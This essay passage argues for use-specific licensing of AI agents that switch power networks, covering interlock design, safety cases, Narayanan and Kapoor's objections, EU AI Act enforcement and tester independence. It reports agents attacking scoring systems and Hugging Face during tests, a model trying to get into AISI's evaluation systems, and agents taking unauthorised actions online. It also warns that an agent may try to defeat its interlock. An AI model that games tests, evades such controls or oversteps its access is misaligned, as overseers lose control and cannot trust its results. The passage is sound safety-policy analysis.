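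The control argument also depends on the agent's failures and the interlock's failures being independent. Suppose the agent gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 operations and the interlock fails to stop one such command in 100. With independent failures, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 operations. But the agents that attacked the scoring systems in their tests were looking for a way round an obstacle. An agent that did this to the interlock would make it much more likely to fail exactly when the agent gives a dangerous command. Two dogs' misses can be correlated because of the weather, but dogs don't try to disable the checks on their work. The interlock therefore has to be physically out of the agent's reach, and somebody should test it against an agent that is trying to defeat it.

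Safety cases have failed badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers it was supposed to find, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A developer that wants to release a model could be tempted to make the same assumption about it. A safety case is only useful if a sceptical outsider with access to the evidence can reject it.

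### The objections of Narayanan and Kapoor

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose licensing powerful AI in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat licences to build or distribute such models, like export controls and bans on open models, as attempts to keep the technology in few hands. They expect these attempts to fail as the knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. The attempts could also do harm, because if everyone relies on a few approved models, a flaw in one reaches every product that depends on it.

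They also argue that a model often lacks the context to tell a harmful use from a harmless one. The same persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. They would put more effort into defences close to where the harm occurs, and into measures that are useful however AI develops, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

These objections are stronger against licensing a model for everything than against licensing it for one job. A regulator can easily find the power company that uses a model, even if it struggles to find everyone who trains one. A licence for a named use also supplies the context that the model lacks, such as the switches, the crews and the spare capacity nearby. The worry about a shared flaw applies to any popular model, with or without a licence.

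Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone will hand important decisions to an agent before it has proved itself on lesser ones. That is a sensible expectation for a power company, and demining authorities follow the same principle when they widen a licence in stages. But it does not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were still taking a test and had not been given an important job. Approval before deployment would not have covered them either, so whoever is right about licences, developers need rules for containing models during testing.

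### The EU's powers and the choice of tester

The European Union's AI Act lets a company release a general-purpose model without a licence or other approval from the European Commission, but the company must keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

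Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if those are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, it can examine the model through the provider's interface or source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

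A demining authority with only these powers could inspect any dog at work and remove it from service, but could not require a test before the dog started work. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 partly makes up for this. Companies that sign it promise to give the Commission a report, by the time of release, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, which is close to a safety case. In many cases they also promise to bring in outside evaluators.

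Suitable evaluators are scarce. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, and Faisal reports that the company funds its public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's models came out best in Gray Swan's results. A licensing authority would want someone else to repeat the tests, though these ties don't make the results wrong. AISI has the expertise and is independent of the companies, but it cannot forbid a release. It also depends on the access that developers give it, and did not have the full reasoning of two OpenAI models in its study of cheating.

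The tester also needs a secure site. In one AISI exercise, where a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but a less careful laboratory might have lost its test answers. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes AISI's August 2026 report that agents using models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions online.

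No single body has all the skills needed to test and license the switching agent. An institute like AISI could test each version of the underlying model once to measure how often it cheats. Engineers who know the network would have to design the switching test. The energy regulator can already order a utility to stop a dangerous practice, so it would be the natural body to grant and revoke the licence.
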